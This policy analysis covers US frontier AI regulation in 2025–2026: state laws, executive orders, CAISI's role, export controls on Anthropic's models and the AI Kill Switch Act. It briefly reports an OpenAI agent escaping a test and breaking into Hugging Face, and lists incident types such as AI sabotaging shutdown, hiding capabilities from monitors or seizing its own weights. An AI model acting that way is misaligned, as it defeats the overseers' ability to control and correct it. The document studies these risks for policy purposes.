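CSIS examined nine frameworks in all, including three other state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and proposals that AI companies had signed or written. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. They differed more over which models and harms to cover. The European rules apply to smaller models and include harms such as large-scale manipulation, which the American bills leave out.

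Stricter measures tended to disappear as the state bills advanced. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but the final version dropped the ban. CSIS attributes much of this to industry opposition. It also cites a review by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 per cent. Such low scores are a serious problem for laws of this type, because a company can comply by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

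CSIS probably underestimates how many companies the laws cover. In May 2026 it counted three models above the 10^26 threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they use, so a model missing from those estimates may still exceed the threshold. The count also matters for federal policy because the House bills of mid-2026 borrowed this threshold and much else from the state laws.

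### Executive Order 14365 and the March 2026 framework

Trump responded to the states on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, whose text is in the Federal Register (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden startups most and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. Until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome national standard", his administration would put pressure on the states in several ways:

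- The Attorney General would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that make models alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
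- States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would explain when federal law already overrides a state law that requires a model to alter truthful outputs.
- The FCC would open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws.

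The last of these is surprising from a President who wanted less regulation, because a federal disclosure standard would bind AI developers. But it could also preempt state laws that conflict with it. Trump asked the FCC only to consider the idea, and the commission could run into the same limit it did in its 1986 Supreme Court case, because it is far from clear that Congress has given it any power over AI models.

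The order did not cancel any state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Political pressure had more effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative there, had written a bill much like California's, with added protections for children who use chatbots, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the letter doesn't seem to have hurt him with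 Republican voters.

The order had also asked Trump's advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. The White House published them on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about four pages of bullet points on subjects from child safety to copyright. The framework states that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on existing regulators with expertise in their own sectors and on industry-led standards.

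The framework would allow states to keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, to decide where data centres go, and to set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalize a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model. The ban on regulating development would probably override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

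The framework offered little to replace state laws on catastrophic risk. It recommended that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, and that they consult developers when planning for any dangers. It did not recommend that developers publish a safety framework, report incidents or submit to tests. On catastrophic risk, the "national standard" was therefore close to the moratorium that the Senate had removed, though it left states more authority on other subjects.

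The wording about a "new" body left some room for argument. Congress could give a rulemaking power to the Commerce Department, which already has several such powers, without creating a body. Giving that power to CAISI is harder to reconcile with the framework, because CAISI exists but has never been a regulator. The framework's preference for existing regulators and industry standards suggests that in March 2026 the White House would have opposed giving CAISI this power.

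### Compulsory testing or voluntary standards

Two bipartisan Senate bills from these months show how far apart members of Congress still were. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the stronger one on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. They had proposed licensing in 2023, but the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would start with compulsory tests and use the results to decide what kind of regulation should follow. This partly answers the objection that licensing was premature.

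The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and design details. Officials would run standardized and classified tests, with testers attacking the model as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it. They would look for signs that a model might deceive its operators, escape their control, help foreign adversaries build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also look for risks of serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, which are much harder to test for in a laboratory.

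A developer that did not comply could not release its model, even as open source. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which would ruin a developer with $500 million in revenue, but one that earns tens of billions could afford it. Biometric Update, however, thought the fine high enough to stop the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. The ban on release is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

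No model would have to pass the tests, so a company could still release one that the report found to have many serious problems. However, the bill sets no deadline for the Energy Department to finish testing and leaves unclear whether a developer is compliant in the meantime. Officials might delay a release for months by repeatedly asking for more material, without formally refusing it. The blog Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers and no new money, but still called it "a de facto regulatory scheme".

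The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether oversight required a new agency. The programme would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

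Hawley and Blumenthal kept the important decisions for Congress. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but unlike an ordinary regulation, it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This would protect developers from an official who wanted to expand the programme. It would also stop the Secretary from lowering the threshold alone as algorithms improved, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that it would have to come down.

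Choosing the Energy Department left CAISI with no role. The department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research, whereas CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The bill also has no system for reporting incidents after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, had argued that testing before release is important "but it is not enough", because officials also need to learn from what goes wrong later. SB 53 provides for incident reports but does not make testing compulsory. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action by June 2026.

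On 26 February 2026 Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had passed the same committee in 2024. The bill would establish CAISI in law and have NIST develop ways to test models and defend them against attack, and standards for labelling synthetic content. It would also pay for prize competitions, make it easier for the government to hire AI experts and order a review of federal regulations that may hinder AI, MeriTalk reported. CAISI could write guidance and performance benchmarks, and NIST would run testbeds with the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

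As in 2024, all of the bill's standards for developers would be voluntary. That helps explain why both a software industry association and advocacy groups that want closer oversight of AI supported it. The industry would get standards without a regulator, and the advocates would get a more secure institute. The bill also fits the White House's advice against a new rulemaking body. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not create such a body either, but the Secretary of Energy's plan could well recommend one.

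## April to August 2026: release controls without a statute, and which agency should decide

In April 2026, weeks after the White House advised Congress against creating a rulemaking body for AI, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to about 40 organizations because it thought the model's hacking abilities were dangerous. No law required this limit or specified what the government should do if the next developer was less careful. By July the administration had tried voluntary agreements, an executive order, export controls and an informal request. CAISI tested models throughout, but officials outside CAISI decided who could use them.

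### Mythos and the new head of CAISI

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Mythos appeared. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of Hegseth's own department, was using Mythos Preview anyway. Senior officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI now talked about balancing innovation and safety. Some considered licensing models the way the FDA approves drugs, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI.

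In the same month CAISI lost its new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarizes a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. The accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. No statute creates the post or protects whoever holds it, so the administration didn't need a legal reason to replace him.

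His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements, like the earlier ones, were entirely voluntary for the companies.

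CAISI could therefore test models from most of the leading American developers, but the public soon heard less about the results. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. Fall resigned in July, after three months in the job.

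### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI security on 21 May. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), he postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary review of models before release.

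The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. They would develop a classified way to measure a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models crossed it. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the company and the government.

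The order doesn't mention CAISI. Under it, the lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new framework might build on CAISI's existing tests anyway, because so much of the government's expertise was at CAISI. But the order covers only hacking, whereas CAISI also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

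Trump relied on his power to direct federal agencies, so the order put no duty on developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless warned clients that a framework "voluntary in form" could have mandatory implications. The order's wording allowed for this. Under one clause, nothing in the section on model releases authorizes a compulsory licence or clearance. But that clause doesn't forbid an agency to require one under another law, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

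### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos 5, but was intended for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

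Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously export without one. The department has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described applying export controls to a model and its use as unprecedented.

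The legal basis looked weak. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions it cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation fits badly with a restriction on every foreign national, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

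Even if that law covers the models, Commerce has to show that using one counts as exporting it. Its rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese developers doing this, which is called distillation. But the rules exclude the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, so the possibility of copying a model is probably not enough to make its use an export. A Biden-era rule would have created an export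 category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June.

It is less clear who made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as the official whose influence had grown most. Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Transformer gave Lutnick a smaller role and described a contest for influence over the President that also involved Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

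In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said no other department had needed to review the letter. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the shutdown, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. Neither account shows that CAISI recommended the controls.

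The technical dispute is also unresolved. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It adds that, in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration replied that Amazon had raised real concerns and Anthropic had not taken them seriously. A published CAISI assessment might have settled much of this dispute.

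On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organizations, which he could change at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

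These were in effect licence conditions, and Anthropic had accepted them without a published standard or a hearing. The company said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar complaint at the July hearing, saying the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

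### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first. The government did not use any legal power to do this. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

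OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government its customers' names and that officials gave feedback on them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied any approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

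The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have ignored the request without breaking any rule. But the request came less than two weeks after the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. However, OpenAI had been showing the White House its model since before Anthropic's shutdown, so its cooperation was not only a response to that threat.

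### CAISI's money and standing, compared with UK AISI

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. BIS was asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement alone.

UK AISI cannot regulate either, but British ministers seem to pay it more attention. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. CAISI's scientists, who include Paul Christiano, are widely considered some of the best in Washington, but no one in government has to follow their advice.

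The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found some that went unreported, since companies choose what goes into these documents and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own reports. Outsiders therefore can't see what CAISI contributed.

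More money would let CAISI test more models, but the British comparison suggests that influence depends at least as much on access to the people in charge. That access can disappear when those people are replaced. A statute could make it more secure by requiring officials to obtain CAISI's findings and respond to them, even if CAISI never became a regulator.

### Which agency should decide

**CAISI** is the natural first choice because it already tests the models and has agreements with five of the main developers. Bullock argues that Congress should move it out of NIST and let it make rules, partly because an agency cannot build expertise in the days or months after an emergency begins. He gives the example of audits, which Illinois makes compulsory without giving any agency explicit power to define a proper one. Companies could therefore choose whichever auditor causes them the least trouble.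 A federal regulator could set minimum requirements and revoke a bad auditor's licence.

Moving CAISI would also protect NIST, whose standards companies trust partly because it doesn't punish them. But CAISI has never written or enforced a binding rule. It would need lawyers and investigators as well as scientists, and $15 million would not pay for many of them.

**Another Commerce office**, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), could supply that experience, since it already issues licences, investigates violations and writes regulations. But it relied on CAISI to assess Anthropic's models. Its powers cover exports, so its June restrictions reached American users only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners. It is also discouraging that Kessler, who might have to write the rules, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national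 security".

A broader objection to the Commerce Department is that its main mission, economic growth, could conflict with keeping a profitable model off the market. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, War or State for this reason. The June controls are evidence against the objection, since Commerce was willing to shut down a leading American product. Commerce was also the department negotiating the product's return two and a half weeks later.

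**The NSA** has the strongest claim to judge hacking risks. It knows what foreign spies can do, and it can use secret information that CAISI can't use in its unclassified tests. It is much less suited to judging whether a model could help make a pathogen. A secret threshold is also hard to combine with ordinary rulemaking, because companies and the public can't comment usefully on a number they aren't allowed to see. The NSA also belongs to a department that was in an open dispute with one of the main developers.

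**The Energy Department**, which would decide under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, has long experience with nuclear secrets and could test for weapons risks at a larger scale than CAISI can. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it too would have a conflict between working with the industry and policing it.

**Homeland Security** is better suited to emergencies. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and can already issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies. It has less claim to expertise on the models.

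**A new agency** would not inherit a mission to promote trade, wage war or support research. It could hire for the job from the start, and Congress could give it authority over all the main risks instead of just exports or hacking. Altman proposed this in 2023. But a new agency would take the longest to set up, and in March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create one. A compromise would be to make CAISI a separate agency within Commerce. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill to write CAISI into law, would have the government study that option.

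Existing regulators would still have plenty to do whichever agency Congress chose. The FTC could act against a developer that misled customers about its safety measures, and the FDA and NHTSA would regulate the medical devices and cars that use frontier models. These agencies know their sectors far better than a frontier AI regulator would, but on their own they would leave the same gap as IBM's 2023 proposal.

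CAISI could reasonably test models while another office wrote rules and Homeland Security handled emergencies, but the law would have to specify who makes the final decision. In June, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were already arguing over whether the Treasury had become too involved, and developers had to negotiate with several offices at once.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give Homeland Security the emergency role. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roll Call's report on the bill, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), described it as part of a wider dispute over model safety that had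 included Anthropic's shutdown in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' text of 13 July, has two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop an AI system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. Unlike the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, the cost threshold corresponds to more training as computing gets cheaper, so the bill would gradually stop covering models of a given size unless CISA changed the definition, which it could do by rule. CISA would have to review the definitions every year.

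CISA would also have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The rules would be due within 90 days of enactment, far sooner than agencies usually finish a rule. The bill doesn't waive notice and comment, so CISA would probably miss the deadline or have to claim good cause to skip it.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

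- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

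After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from restricting one user to a complete shutdown, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn its users as far as practical. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the request was pending, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

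Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, the fines for a company that barely met the revenue test would equal a year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

Anthropic would have had more protection under this bill than it had in June, including a written list of grounds and a quick route to a court. The bill probably would not have allowed the Fable order, because a jailbreak that researchers report to the government is not one of the four incidents, and the Secretary cannot act until an incident has happened. That is a sensible limit on a drastic power, but it leaves the government without a legal way to stop a release when tests show a serious danger in advance.

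The bill also might not cover the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agent got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company would have good reason to read the phrase broadly. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

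The bill gives CAISI no role. CISA would have to judge whether a model had hidden an intention or pursued the wrong goal, which is the kind of question CAISI's scientists are better equipped to answer. The bill requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary, but this does not guarantee that CAISI's scientists will be consulted.

### Should the tester also regulate?

A common argument for keeping CAISI out of regulation is that companies would stop cooperating with it. Their engineers now help CAISI test unreleased models. If CAISI could fine the companies for what it found, their lawyers might tell the engineers to say as little as possible.

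Aviation offers some evidence that a body separate from the regulator can be the better choice when safety depends on people volunteering information about themselves. In 1975 the FAA started a programme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. NASA took over the reports in 1976 so that people would not have to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns.

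Congress separated accident investigation from regulation for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, while the FAA writes the rules and certifies aircraft. The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and a 1974 law made it fully independent so that it could criticize the department freely. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the NTSB urged the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots react to several alarms at once. The board cannot make the FAA change a rule, but the department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. The board can also subpoena evidence.

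The aviation model therefore supports an independent investigator for AI incidents more clearly than an independent tester. The FAA has the power to examine an aircraft before certifying it, and manufacturers cooperate because they can't sell the aircraft otherwise. A frontier developer would have the same incentive to cooperate if the law required a test before release, but it might still be less open about problems the test was not designed to find.

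Events in 2026 also count against the strongest version of the argument. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, and the government then took the model off the market. Anthropic kept cooperating and offered to expand officials' access to its models before release, the first of four commitments that GovConWire listed. OpenAI sent its experts to Washington during the same weeks. These cases show that a threat of sanctions need not end access, but they are weak evidence of how candid the companies would be under a permanent regulator, because both badly needed the government's agreement at the time.

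CAISI is not really separate from enforcement now, either. Its assessments go to a department whose Secretary can restrict a model by letter, and Kessler named CAISI when Congress asked him where the analysis behind such a letter comes from. Companies therefore already have reason to worry about giving CAISI evidence. Rulemaking power would give CAISI more influence over how the government used that evidence, and would give companies published standards to meet. To keep some of the benefits of separation, Congress could bar officials from fining a company for a problem it promptly reported and fixed, and have an independent board investigate serious incidents, including any the regulator had failed to prevent.

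## June and July 2026: Congress drafts binding rules for frontier developers

On 4 June 2026, eight days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to regulate frontier AI. Most of its duties for developers would have expired after three years. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would be permanent. It would let a new Commerce Department official make binding rules for developers and let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency.

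### The Great American AI Act draft

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that two more members from each party backed the 269-page draft and that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its 2026 funding. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to IVOs, the licensed private assessors. It could pay technical experts more than the usual federal pay scale allows, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Its director would take part in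 any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would have given CAISI's scientists a better hearing than they got in June, although nobody would have had to act on their findings.

CAISI's own standards for developers would stay voluntary, but the draft gave two officials the power to write binding rules. CAISI's director would license the IVOs and regulate their independence and methods. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the director, would write the regulations for developers, which could cover the thresholds and methods developers use to assess catastrophic risk.

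To address the worry that companies would stop confiding in CAISI, the draft barred any government from regulating an activity using information a company had given CAISI about it. This clause might have been too broad. The same section had CAISI run the audit system, so a developer could have argued that officials could not use its audit filings against it.

Large developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report safety incidents within 15 days and undergo a check by an IVO every six months. Most of these duties closely resemble those in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In an improvement on California's SB 53, developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

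In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, where development meant everything a developer does before deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said that the draft would turn the three state frontier laws into national standards. It would also override a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. States could still regulate how people use AI, and injured people could still sue under ordinary product liability law. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, it is often hard to tell where development ends and deployment begins. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required a company to change how it trains a chatbot might not.

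Preemption, the developers' duties and the section that established CAISI would all have ended after three years. This was at least even-handed, because the states would have regained their powers when the federal duties lapsed, but it left little time for rulemaking. The Secretary had no deadline for the regulations, and economically significant rules take about two and a half years on Public Citizen's figures, so a rule might have been in force for only a few months. The draft also gave large developers one year to hire a licensed IVO, although CAISI could not license anyone until it had written the licensing rules.

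### A separate bill for CAISI

Obernolte also tried to write CAISI into law without the more contentious parts of the draft. His *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June, would establish a centre for research, development and evaluation of AI systems. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's Republicans.

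The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both because he accepted that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said CAISI should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

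The unanimous vote shows that both parties were willing to make CAISI permanent as a tester. It is little evidence of how willing they were to regulate, since the hard questions were in Obernolte's other bill.

### A new rulemaker in the Commerce Department

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it before the November revision, keeps the June draft's part on frontier models but drops the chapters on jobs, research and cybersecurity. It gives rulemaking power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

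The bill never mentions CAISI. The Secretary could give this official's job to CAISI's director or tell CAISI's scientists to support the new office, but would not have to do either. The department could therefore end up with testers in one office and legal powers in another, as it did in 2024. The bill also authorizes no money for the Under Secretary. The only fees it provides for would cover the cost of keeping a register of large developers.

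The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on:

- the minimum requirements for a frontier AI framework;
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs, including conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment;
- how to tell when a change to a model, or to a framework, is large enough to require a new report or a published justification.

The Under Secretary could also write rules on the format of reports, what companies may redact and how state attorneys general receive information. All of these regulations would have to go through notice and comment. Even an ordinary rule takes a median of 401 days, according to the Cato Institute. That is more than twice as long as the bill allows, so a new office with no budget of its own would very probably be late.

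Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of enactment even if the rules on frameworks were unfinished. In that case, they would follow the list in the statute, which covers matters such as how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. By contrast, the one-year deadline for very large developers to hire an IVO would start only when the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client. This fixes the timing problem in the June draft, but it would also let an administration that disliked the assessments delay them by not licensing anyone. Somebody might sue to force the department to act, but that would take more time.

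The FRONTIER Act also leaves unclear how far the rules on frameworks could go. The June draft expressly let the Secretary regulate the thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act refers only to "minimum requirements" for frameworks, and the statutory list mostly requires a developer to explain how it does things. An ambitious Under Secretary could argue that a minimum requirement can be substantive, such as a certain level of protection for a model's weights. A developer would reply that Congress had authorized rules about what a plan must discuss and had left the company to decide what to commit to. On that reading, the Under Secretary would lose most of the power to set binding safety standards.

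### Three tiers of developer

The duties depend on a company's size and add up from one tier to the next:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | publish and follow a framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register; report on risks from using its own models internally |
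| Very large frontier developer | also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | have a licensed IVO assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The spending test is new. California's law counts only revenue, so a laboratory that spends billions on training before it has much to sell may escape the heavier duties there. The FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory once it had taken in $50 million over three years. But the test also exempts some companies that California's law covers. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework in California but not under the FRONTIER Act.

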